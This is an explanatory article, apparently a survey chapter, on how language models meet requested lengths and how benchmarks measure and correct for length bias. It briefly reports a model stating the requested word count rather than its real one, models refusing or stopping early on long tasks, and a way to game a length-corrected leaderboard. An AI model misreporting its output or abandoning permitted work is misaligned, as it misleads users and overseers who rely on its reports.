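When a user specifies a length, evaluators don't have to decide how much text is enough. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 tasks, including questions, summaries and creative writing. It combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts. Half are in English, with lengths in words, and half in Chinese, with lengths in characters.

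The deviation *D* is the error as a share of the target:

*D* = (actual length − target length) / target length

A response of 80 words for a target of 100 has a deviation of −0.2. Positive and negative deviations would cancel out in an average, so the researchers convert each one into a score from 0 to 100. For "equal to" instructions,

score = 100 × e^(5*D*) if the response is too short
score = 100 × e^(−2*D*) otherwise

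| Size of the error | Score if too short | Score if too long |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.7 | 81.9 |
| 20% | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 36.8 |

The formula penalizes short responses more than long ones because a user can delete extra text but can't easily add what is missing. That is reasonable for a report, but not for a form with a strict character limit. Fairly small errors can also produce a low score, since a model whose responses were always 10% too short would score only about 61.

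By this measure, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 on "equal to" instructions:

| Model | Average error | "Equal to" score | "At most" score | "At least" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% | 54.3 | 96.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
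| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 23% | 48.7 | 99.9 | 89.3 |

The two measures for "equal to" can rank models differently. Doubao had a smaller average error than Claude but also a lower score. Claude probably came close to the requested length more often but sometimes wrote far too much. Writing too much can raise the average error without limit, but it can't push a score below zero.

Scores generally fell as the requested length grew. o3-mini always scored above 80 on targets of up to 128 words and above 70 on targets of up to 2,048 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37 between 256 and 2,048 words. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40. Models tended to write too much for short targets and too little for long ones. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average used what the researchers call "lazy strategies", such as stopping early or refusing the task.

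Some of these failures may come from a limit on how much a model can write. In another experiment, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if a model's stated maximum was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reliably reached the target even in the longest tenth of their responses. Most of the others stopped well before their stated maximum.

The researchers also asked models to report how many words they had written. GLM-4-9B reported the number the user had requested even when its response was a different length, so a user who trusted the report would be worse off than one who had no report.

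### Training models to respect a limit

GPT-4o's score of 97.0 on "at most" instructions seems to conflict with an earlier result. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o exceeded word limits in 39.0% of its responses, and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in 49.3%.

The difference comes mainly from how the two tests set their limits. Yuan and colleagues collected answers to 802 general requests from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large without setting a limit, then used the length of the shortest answer to each request as its limit. Most models therefore had to write less than they normally would. Many of LIFEBench's limits are so high that an ordinary answer falls within them. LIFEBench also gives partial credit, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted a response as a violation if it was a single word over. Their word counter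 splits "don't" into two words, so a few of those violations may not be real.

To improve compliance, they altered the data used in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses where one is marked as better. Suppose the better response to a request has 200 words and the worse one has 120. The researchers make two new examples from this pair:

1. They add a limit of 210 words. Both responses meet it, so the 200-word response is still better.
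2. They add a limit between 120 and 200 words, such as 150. The 200-word response now breaks the limit, so the 120-word response becomes the better one.

If the better response is also the shorter one, it stays the better one in both new examples. The model therefore learns that a limit outweighs quality only when a response breaks the limit.

This training reduced Llama 2 70B's violation rate to 7.1%, from 65.8% with ordinary preference training. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original size, the ordinary model broke almost all of them, while the specially trained one still broke fewer than 10%. Without a limit in the prompt, the specially trained model's responses averaged 220 words, compared with 211 for the ordinary model, so it had not simply learned to be brief.

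A length limit can also force a model to leave out useful content. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 when its plans had to fit in 3,000 words. Without the limit, its plans were three times as long and it scored 0.562. Across all the models tested, scores also correlated much more strongly with length without the limit. With the limit, the test therefore measures how well a model chooses its most important points as well as whether it knows them.

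### Why counting words is hard

Language models write in tokens, so counting tokens doesn't give the number of words. Xie and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* that the standard design of these models also has no built-in word counter.

Models do learn approximate substitutes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their widths on the page, but by the third line it usually put the breaks in the right places, for line widths from 15 to 150 characters. The researchers found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compares the sum with the length of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. Its internal count is imprecise, however. Estimates of the count from the model's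 internal activity were typically off by about five characters, and the individual signals covered wider ranges as the line grew longer.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism for words. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences with a set number of words and a set final word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always hit the exact count when asked for fewer than 11 words. At 24 words, its median error was still under four words.

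The researchers traced this to three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads' combined signal grows as the sentence approaches the requested length. To check that the model uses the stored length, they copied its internal activity from a prompt with a short target into a run with a longer one. The model then became much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length.

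Language models can keep an approximate word count over a sentence, so it is too strong to say that they can't count words, but keeping count over 2,000 words is much harder. *TASE* (2025) shows a similar pattern at intermediate lengths. Accuracy fell sharply for most models as texts grew longer, although one leading model stayed accurate up to 250 words.

Models also aren't good at counting tokens, even though they generate text in tokens. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for summaries of 100 to 400 tokens or words. It missed the token targets by 109 tokens on average and the word targets by only 33 words, perhaps because people mention word counts far more often than token counts. Any reported result therefore has to include the unit. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a version of LIFEBench with targets in tokens, so its scores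 can't be compared with the original ones.

### Counting aids and newer training

Since the internal count is unreliable, one solution is to write the count in the text. Xie and Lee told models to write, before each word, the number of words remaining, and removed the numbers afterwards. For texts of up to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% with an ordinary instruction.

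Output takes much longer to generate with this method, and the writing can be worse. On a set of varied requests, the countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality rating by almost a point. When the model wrote a free draft first and then a counted version, its rating rose from 4.06 to 5.33, but it matched the exact length only 66.9% of the time.

Reasoning models can do something similar before they answer. LIFEBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised, which helped with short targets but not with long ones. Reasoning models did not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7 on "equal to" instructions, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, scored 54.3.

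Another option is to let a program count. Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the current length. This raised the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target from 6.1% to 47.5%, and their quality hardly changed. On general questions, the models sometimes reached the target by padding, which made the answers worse. Many current models can run code, so they could count the words of a draft in the same way. LIFEBench tested models from early 2025 or before without such help, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current model with tools can do.

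Training can also make a model better at counting its own words. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on LIFEBench, rewarded small open models for getting close to a target length and also trained them to count the words in their own responses. Training on counting alone barely changed how well the models hit their targets. The reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 53.8 to 70.9, and the two together raised it to 80.6.

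As a side effect, Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on school arithmetic and from 85.9% to 81.4% on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-7B kept its other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 80.6 is not directly comparable with o3-mini's 75.4, because the newer study left out targets above 4,000 words, where every model in the original test did badly.

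## AlpacaEval and a brevity experiment: whether longer answers are better

A length test compares a response's length with a target the user set. Many other tests, of which AlpacaEval is the best known, ask a judge which of two responses is better. Length can sway the verdict even though the judge isn't asked about it.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

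Models could raise this score by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, enough to overtake an early version of GPT-4 that scored 22.1%. AlpacaEval's designers had randomized the order of the two responses but did not correct for length, because they found that people had a similar preference for longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, models gained more from this bias than they would have with human judges.

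### The 2024 length correction

Dubois and colleagues' remedy was to estimate how much of the judge's preference comes from length and then subtract it. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

*q* = logistic(*M* + *L* + *P*)

Here *q* is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. *M* reflects the general strength of the model compared with the baseline, and *P* adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length term is

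*L* = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra 100 words matter less when a response is already much longer than the one it is compared with. The researchers get the corrected score by setting *L* to zero for every prompt and averaging the new predictions.

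Take an invented model that is slightly weaker than the baseline and writes longer responses. On one prompt, its response is longer by one standard deviation, and φ is 1:

| | With length | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length term | 0.76 | 0 |
| Prompt term | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.36 | −0.40 |
| Predicted preference | 59% | 40% |

The model wins on the original score and loses on the corrected one. The real corrections were sometimes as large. In this table, each arrow leads from the original win rate to the corrected one, in percent:

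| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The researchers define gameability as the relative spread of a model's win rate across the three instructions, and the correction reduced it from 25% to 10%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. The comparison covered only 38 models and the increase in correlation had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

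Chatbot Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length either. The improvement, if real, suggests that the judge favored long responses more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because the voters may have been biased too.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak responses down to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the bad results to their length. A version of GPT-4 doctored this way scored 3.7% on the original metric but 25.9% on a simple version of the corrected one. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

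### What the correction removes

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) therefore split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They estimate it using conditional entropy.

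Their experiments show that judges don't reward length alone. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the repeated version lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

Hu and colleagues then asked people to compare GPT-4's answers under three instructions with its ordinary answers. These are the win rates:

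| Instruction | Human voters | Judge, original | Judge, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The original score was within about five points of the human votes each time, and the correction moved it further away. The corrected score has a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, but that result comes from a different kind of comparison. Dubois and colleagues mostly compared different models, whose answers vary in quality for many reasons besides length. Hu and colleagues compared one model with itself and changed little except the amount of detail, which is the hardest case for the correction.

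The regression can't distinguish useful explanation from padding, because both make a response longer. It removes the effect of whatever tends to accompany length, good or bad. That makes sense for estimating how two models would compare at equal length, but not for measuring which response a user would prefer. Agreement with human voters can't settle which of these to measure, since voters may be impressed by length too.

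Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, matches lengths before the comparison. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each response with the reference from the same range. The judge's win rates then came within about a percentage point of the human ones. But the ranges are wide enough that a 50-word response can be compared with a 190-word reference, which may partly explain why concise answers still won only 29.6% of the human votes.

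Reward models, another name for preference models like the one Pyatkin and colleagues used, can introduce the same preference during training. Hu and colleagues tested ten of them, and all ten scored detailed answers highest on average, ordinary answers next and concise answers lowest. Detailed answers may deserve some of that advantage, but training on these scores can push a model to write at length even when a short answer would do.

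Longer responses explain only part of the gains from preference training. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, this training increased average response length from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 points. The win rate on AdapAlpaca still rose by 7.0 points.

### How leaderboards handle length in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a similar regression on human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which dates from 2024. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts the chance that model A beats model B from the difference in strength. The corrected ranking adds style features *z*, each with a weight γ:

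*P*(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γ*z*)

The features are differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Li and colleagues divide the length difference by the sum of the two lengths. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues concede Hu and colleagues' point that a step-by-step explanation can make a response both longer and better, so the regression would count some of its value as style.

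As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its other rankings, including those for web development and images, come in only one version. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search ranking would show scores without style control by default, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

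Arena has since added more corrections. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts a user's existing chat. Voters in these comparisons favored the response on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each bias. In June, Arena launched a separate ranking for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. This ranking also uses users' behavior, such as whether they download the resulting files or ask for another attempt.

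Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) indicates how large the bias is among people. On this leaderboard, a response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordier models on YapBench, from first place to fourth. Voters also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests voters may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

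### The brevity experiment

Votes measure preference rather than correctness. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked at accuracy and argued that large models get some problems wrong because they write too much.

The study tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics). On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

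Hakim then gave these 115 problems to seven of the models with three different prompts. The control prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for arithmetic, an answer of at most 10 words for BoolQ, and a letter with a one-sentence explanation for the multiple-choice questions. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Three small models | Four large models | Gap |
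|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The large models gained 26.3 points from the brief prompt, while the small ones lost 3.1. The prompt cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. These models did slightly worse with the direct prompt than with the brief one, so a little reasoning seems to have helped.

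Despite the paper's title, the small models still led overall. The large models moved ahead only on GSM8K, by 7.7 points, and on MMLU-STEM, by 15.9. These results come from 13 and 11 problems respectively, so the GSM8K lead amounts to one extra correct answer per model. On BoolQ, the gap did not shrink.

### Did the extra words cause the errors?

Hakim calls the experiment causal evidence that verbosity makes large models err. The prompts were assigned by design, so changing the prompt did change the scores, but the prompts differed in more than length, so the experiment can't attribute the change to verbosity alone.

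For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". The brief prompt also told the model to reply with a letter, which makes the answer much easier for a program to find. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, and responses were cut off at 512 tokens even if they hadn't reached one. For arithmetic, one of the program's patterns takes a number that follows an equals sign, which in a long solution could be an intermediate result. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were already correct under the control prompt but were marked wrong, like those that the strict text pattern missed in Kurt's rescoring of the JSON experiments.

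Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is reassuring for the full set of problems, but less so for these 115. They were selected because large models appeared to fail them, and a misread answer makes a model look wrong, so misreadings should be more common among them.

The selection also makes it harder to attribute the improvement to brevity. The models always chose their most probable token, so repeating the control prompt would mostly repeat the same mistakes, while any new prompt could correct some of them. An instruction unrelated to brevity might therefore have produced some improvement, but the experiment didn't include one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small models had been selected for their successes and should then have lost more than 3.1 points.

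The evidence that long responses cause these errors is also weak. If they did, responses should be longer on the 115 problems than on the others, but the difference was statistically significant only on BoolQ, the one dataset where the brief prompt failed to narrow the gap.

The choice of models is also a problem. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's threshold of 70 billion. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, and so describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

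Even if the whole effect is real, it is weak evidence about brevity in general. A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems adds about 2 points to a model's score on the full set. Hakim did not test the brief prompt on the remaining problems, where a loss of only 2.2 points would cancel that gain. A better experiment would use randomly chosen problems and the same answer format in every condition, with a control prompt that is reworded but sets no length limit.

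### Hidden reasoning and tokens per task

The models in the brevity experiment reasoned in the visible response, so limiting its length also limited their reasoning. Reasoning models can instead reason at length out of the user's sight and then reply with one word, which would count as perfectly concise on YapBench.

More hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily produce an answer that people prefer. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts, but differed little from them on the easier prompts that made up most conversations. The two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place before correction for style. After the correction, which includes loading time, the thinking version dropped to third.

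Users still pay for the hidden tokens, in money and in waiting time. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in June 2026, it added a measure that reflects this:

tokens per task = total output tokens used on the index / number of tasks

It introduced cost per task and time per task on the same basis. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task and took 6.4 minutes to generate its output. GPT-5.5 scored one point lower on the index, but cost $0.99 and took 3.7 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes, longer than the more capable Opus 4.8, because it used more tokens.

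Cost is a poor substitute for a token count because prices differ so much. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, cost only $0.04 per task. Token counts aren't fully comparable between companies either, which is why YapBench counts characters. A low count can also mean that a model stopped early, so it should be read alongside the model's score. The total also doesn't show whether the tokens were useful.

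Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure for that. They use a capable language model to map which steps in a chain of reasoning support which later ones. A step is off-path if no route leads from it to the final answer. For example, if a model asked for the area of a rectangle writes down the two sides, then the perimeter, then the area, the perimeter step is off-path.

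They then estimate predictive dependence, which is how much the model's probabilities for each step, and for the answer, depend on the steps before it:

inefficiency = predictive dependence in off-path steps / total predictive dependence

This differs from brevity, because a short chain can include an influential detour and a long one can include an aside that hardly matters. The researchers checked the measure by asking Qwen3-30B to reason more or less efficiently on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

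| Instruction | Inefficiency | Tokens in off-path steps | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 140 | 601 |
| Avoid redundant reasoning | 17.7% | 63 | 481 |
| Elaborate on off-path steps | 48.5% | 375 | 968 |

Without a special instruction, off-path steps made up 23% of the tokens but 36% of the predictive dependence, so a token count would have understated their role. The method requires the full reasoning and the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to services that hide them.

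Inefficiency was not consistently related to accuracy. When Liu and colleagues deleted the off-path steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. In these models, which have 3 to 30 billion parameters, the extra steps mostly wasted tokens rather than causing errors. The test may miss some harm, however, because the deleted steps could already have influenced the ones that remained.

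## The reliable@k test: the same instruction in other words

Most of the tests so far use only one wording for each instruction, so a model may pass with that wording and fail with a user's. Dong and colleagues looked for such failures with "cousin prompts", which differ slightly from an IFEval prompt but have a similar intent.

A pilot experiment used 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied both the kind of limit ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many of the prompts.

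### How the cousin prompts are made

For the main test, a language model wrote nine cousins for each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Its cousins include these:

| Kind of cousin | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Only the phrasing | "The post should be at least 400 words long" |
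| Distractor | An extra format rule, which the program doesn't check | Plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The value of a constraint, or the task | Around 450 words |

Reconfiguration changes the task only when the constraint has no adjustable value, as with "reply in JSON".

Automatic rewording often goes wrong. In *State of What Art?* (2024), people checked about 5,000 machine-written paraphrases of instructions and rejected 10% of them on one set of tasks and 16% on another. If 10% of cousin prompts were faulty, only 39% of groups of nine would have no faulty prompts.

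Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check every cousin against the code that would score the response. It rejected prompts that contradicted themselves or didn't clearly state what the code would test. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 cousins with deliberate errors, though accidental errors may be harder to spot. The researchers also corrected some of IFEval's own prompts. One told the model to use the letter "o" at least six times, but the scoring code required fewer than six.

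### Equal averages, different reliability

For each group of *k* versions of a prompt,

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* versions, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all groups. Reliable@10 covers the original prompt and its nine cousins, and reliable@1 is the ordinary IFEval score. A response passes a version only if it meets every constraint under the strict check.

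Suppose two invented models each receive five instructions in five wordings:

| Instruction | Wordings passed by Model C | Wordings passed by Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average accuracy | 20/25 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Reliable@5 | 4/5 = 80% | 0/5 = 0% |

Model C fails one instruction in every wording but follows the others in any wording. Model D can follow all of them but fails each one in some wording. If that wording is different for each instruction, both models will score 80% on a test that uses only the original wording.

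### How far scores fell

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table adds the reliable@10 that each model would have if every cousin were as easy as the original and failures were independent:

| Model | IFEval | Reliable@10 | Relative fall | Reliable@10 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 43.9% |
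| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's score fell the least in relative terms, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell the most. Some drop is almost inevitable, because a model has ten chances to fail instead of one. All five models scored much higher than they would have if their failures were independent, so they tended to fail the same prompts in every version. The size of the drop is therefore not good evidence that a model is unusually sensitive to wording, especially for weak models.

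The change in ranking is more informative. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10, just ahead of a model that scored 88.4% on IFEval.

The researchers also ran the original prompts ten times each, which gives an idea of the sampling noise:

| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
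| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For the three Qwen models, repeating the same prompt lowered scores by more than half as many points as using cousin prompts did. The two drops can't simply be subtracted, because the repeated runs used a temperature of 1 and the cousin prompts a temperature of zero. But the cousin prompts lowered scores more in all four models even without that extra randomness, so noise doesn't explain the whole drop.

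### Rewording or a harder task?

Only three of the nine cousins ask for exactly the same thing as the original. These are the reliable@4 scores for the original and its three cousins of each kind:

| Model | Rewording | Distractor | Reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

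Rewording lowered scores the least. It took 3.2 points off Llama 3.3's IFEval score, while each of the other two changes took off about 12.

The researchers call the differences between cousins subtle, but they told the language model doing the reconfiguration that revised tasks and constraints should typically be "more challenging" than the originals. In the blog post example, "around 450 words" limits the length in both directions, whereas "at least 400" sets only a minimum. The pilot experiment had already shown that "around" is harder for models. A distractor also makes the task harder, even though the program ignores it, because the model still has to fit one more rule into the same text. In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, pass rates on individual constraints fell as the number of constraints grew.

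Dong and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of change probably make a response harder to plan and write, but they don't control for this. Their checker tests whether a cousin is valid, not whether it is as easy as the original. A comparison with unrelated prompts of the same difficulty would have helped. They argue that most cousins must be valid because GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups. That is fair, but if even 1% of cousins were impossible, a perfect model could pass only about 91% of groups.

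Reliable@10 therefore depends on both how unstable a model is and how difficult the instructions are. The rewording score measures instability better, and by that measure the strongest models are fairly stable.

The drop from pass rate to reliable@10 also depended on the constraint. Averaged over six strong models, the pass rate for writing entirely in capitals was 79.7%, but reliable@10 was 38.7%. For JSON, the two figures were 92.5% and 56.8%, and for including a title they were 99.1% and 96.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with capitals because they have not learned which tokens contain lowercase letters.

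### What helped

The most effective remedy was to sample several responses and use a program to choose one that passes. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model when each gave a single response. Gains leveled off at around 12 samples. Like the retries in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, this method requires a program that can check the rules. In the experiment, the selector used the same kind of check as the test.

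Training on other cousin prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 from 34.8% to over 45%, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. The training cousins came from the same IFEval prompts as the test prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar instructions.

More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. A system prompt that described the model as highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

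The researchers also tried to predict which prompts a model would fail. The models' stated confidence predicted failures barely better than guessing. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity did better, scoring about 0.76 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that is still too low to rely on.

### Twelve ways to ask for eight words

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of difficulty by changing only the wording of a rule. They wrote 100 short factual requests, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed the target in twelve ways. Each model answered every version three times, and a program counted the words in each entire response.

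With the plain wording, "Answer using exactly 8 words", the models passed 49.5% of the time. This table shows how other wordings changed the pass rate:

| Wording | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words. | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words. | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly 8 words.* | −6.7 |
| Do not use more or fewer than 8 words. | −10.4 |
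| Your answer should have no length other than 8 words. | −12.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8.* | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than 8. | −20.5 |
| Use no word count except 8. | −30.5 |

The figures cover eleven models, or nine for the rows with an asterisk, and each compares a wording with the plain one on the same models. Zhan and colleagues tested thirteen models but left two Gemini models out of these averages. Those two models' recorded answers were only about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the researchers collected them.

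Sampling noise can't explain the averages. When the researchers ran the plain wording again, the pass rate was 49.2%, almost the same as before.

Negative wording doesn't fully explain the lower pass rates. "Do not fail to" didn't reduce them, while a positive sentence with the number at the end reduced them nearly as much as "avoid using" did. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 80.7% of the time with the plain wording and 83.0% with "avoid using", but only 35.7% with the number at the end.

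Five people judged what six of the wordings required. All five read both the plain wording and "no length other than" as requiring the exact count, yet the pass rates for these two wordings differed by 12.2 points. "Use no word count except" was slightly less clear, with 90% of judgments for an exact count. Few users would phrase a request that way, so its 30-point drop matters less in practice than the 18-point drop with an ordinary sentence.

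Requiring an exact word count also makes small errors look large. With the plain wording, responses missed the target by 0.71 words on average. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" wording lowered the pass rate by only 8.8 points, from 89.4% to 80.6%.

The effect of a wording also depends on the rule. When the rule was to use a keyword exactly once, the "avoid" wording lowered the pass rate from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because models left the keyword out. For a JSON rule, the "avoid" wording raised the pass rate from 13.1% to 20.6%. GPT-4o mini accounts for most of that rise, and three of the six models never passed more than 1% of the time, so the JSON result is weak evidence about models in general.

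### Rankings built on one wording

With "Use no word count except", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models that could be ranked under both wordings, 24.1% changed order. The other four wordings in the same comparison changed the order of between 7.4% and 18.5% of such pairs.

Some of these reversals are noise. 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) also changed order between the two runs of the plain wording, all of them models with similar scores, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus 4.8's drop in pass rate, from 80.7% to 24.0%, was far too large to be noise. A ranking based on one wording can therefore be wrong even about the top model, and small gaps in the middle of the table are weak evidence of a real difference under any wording.

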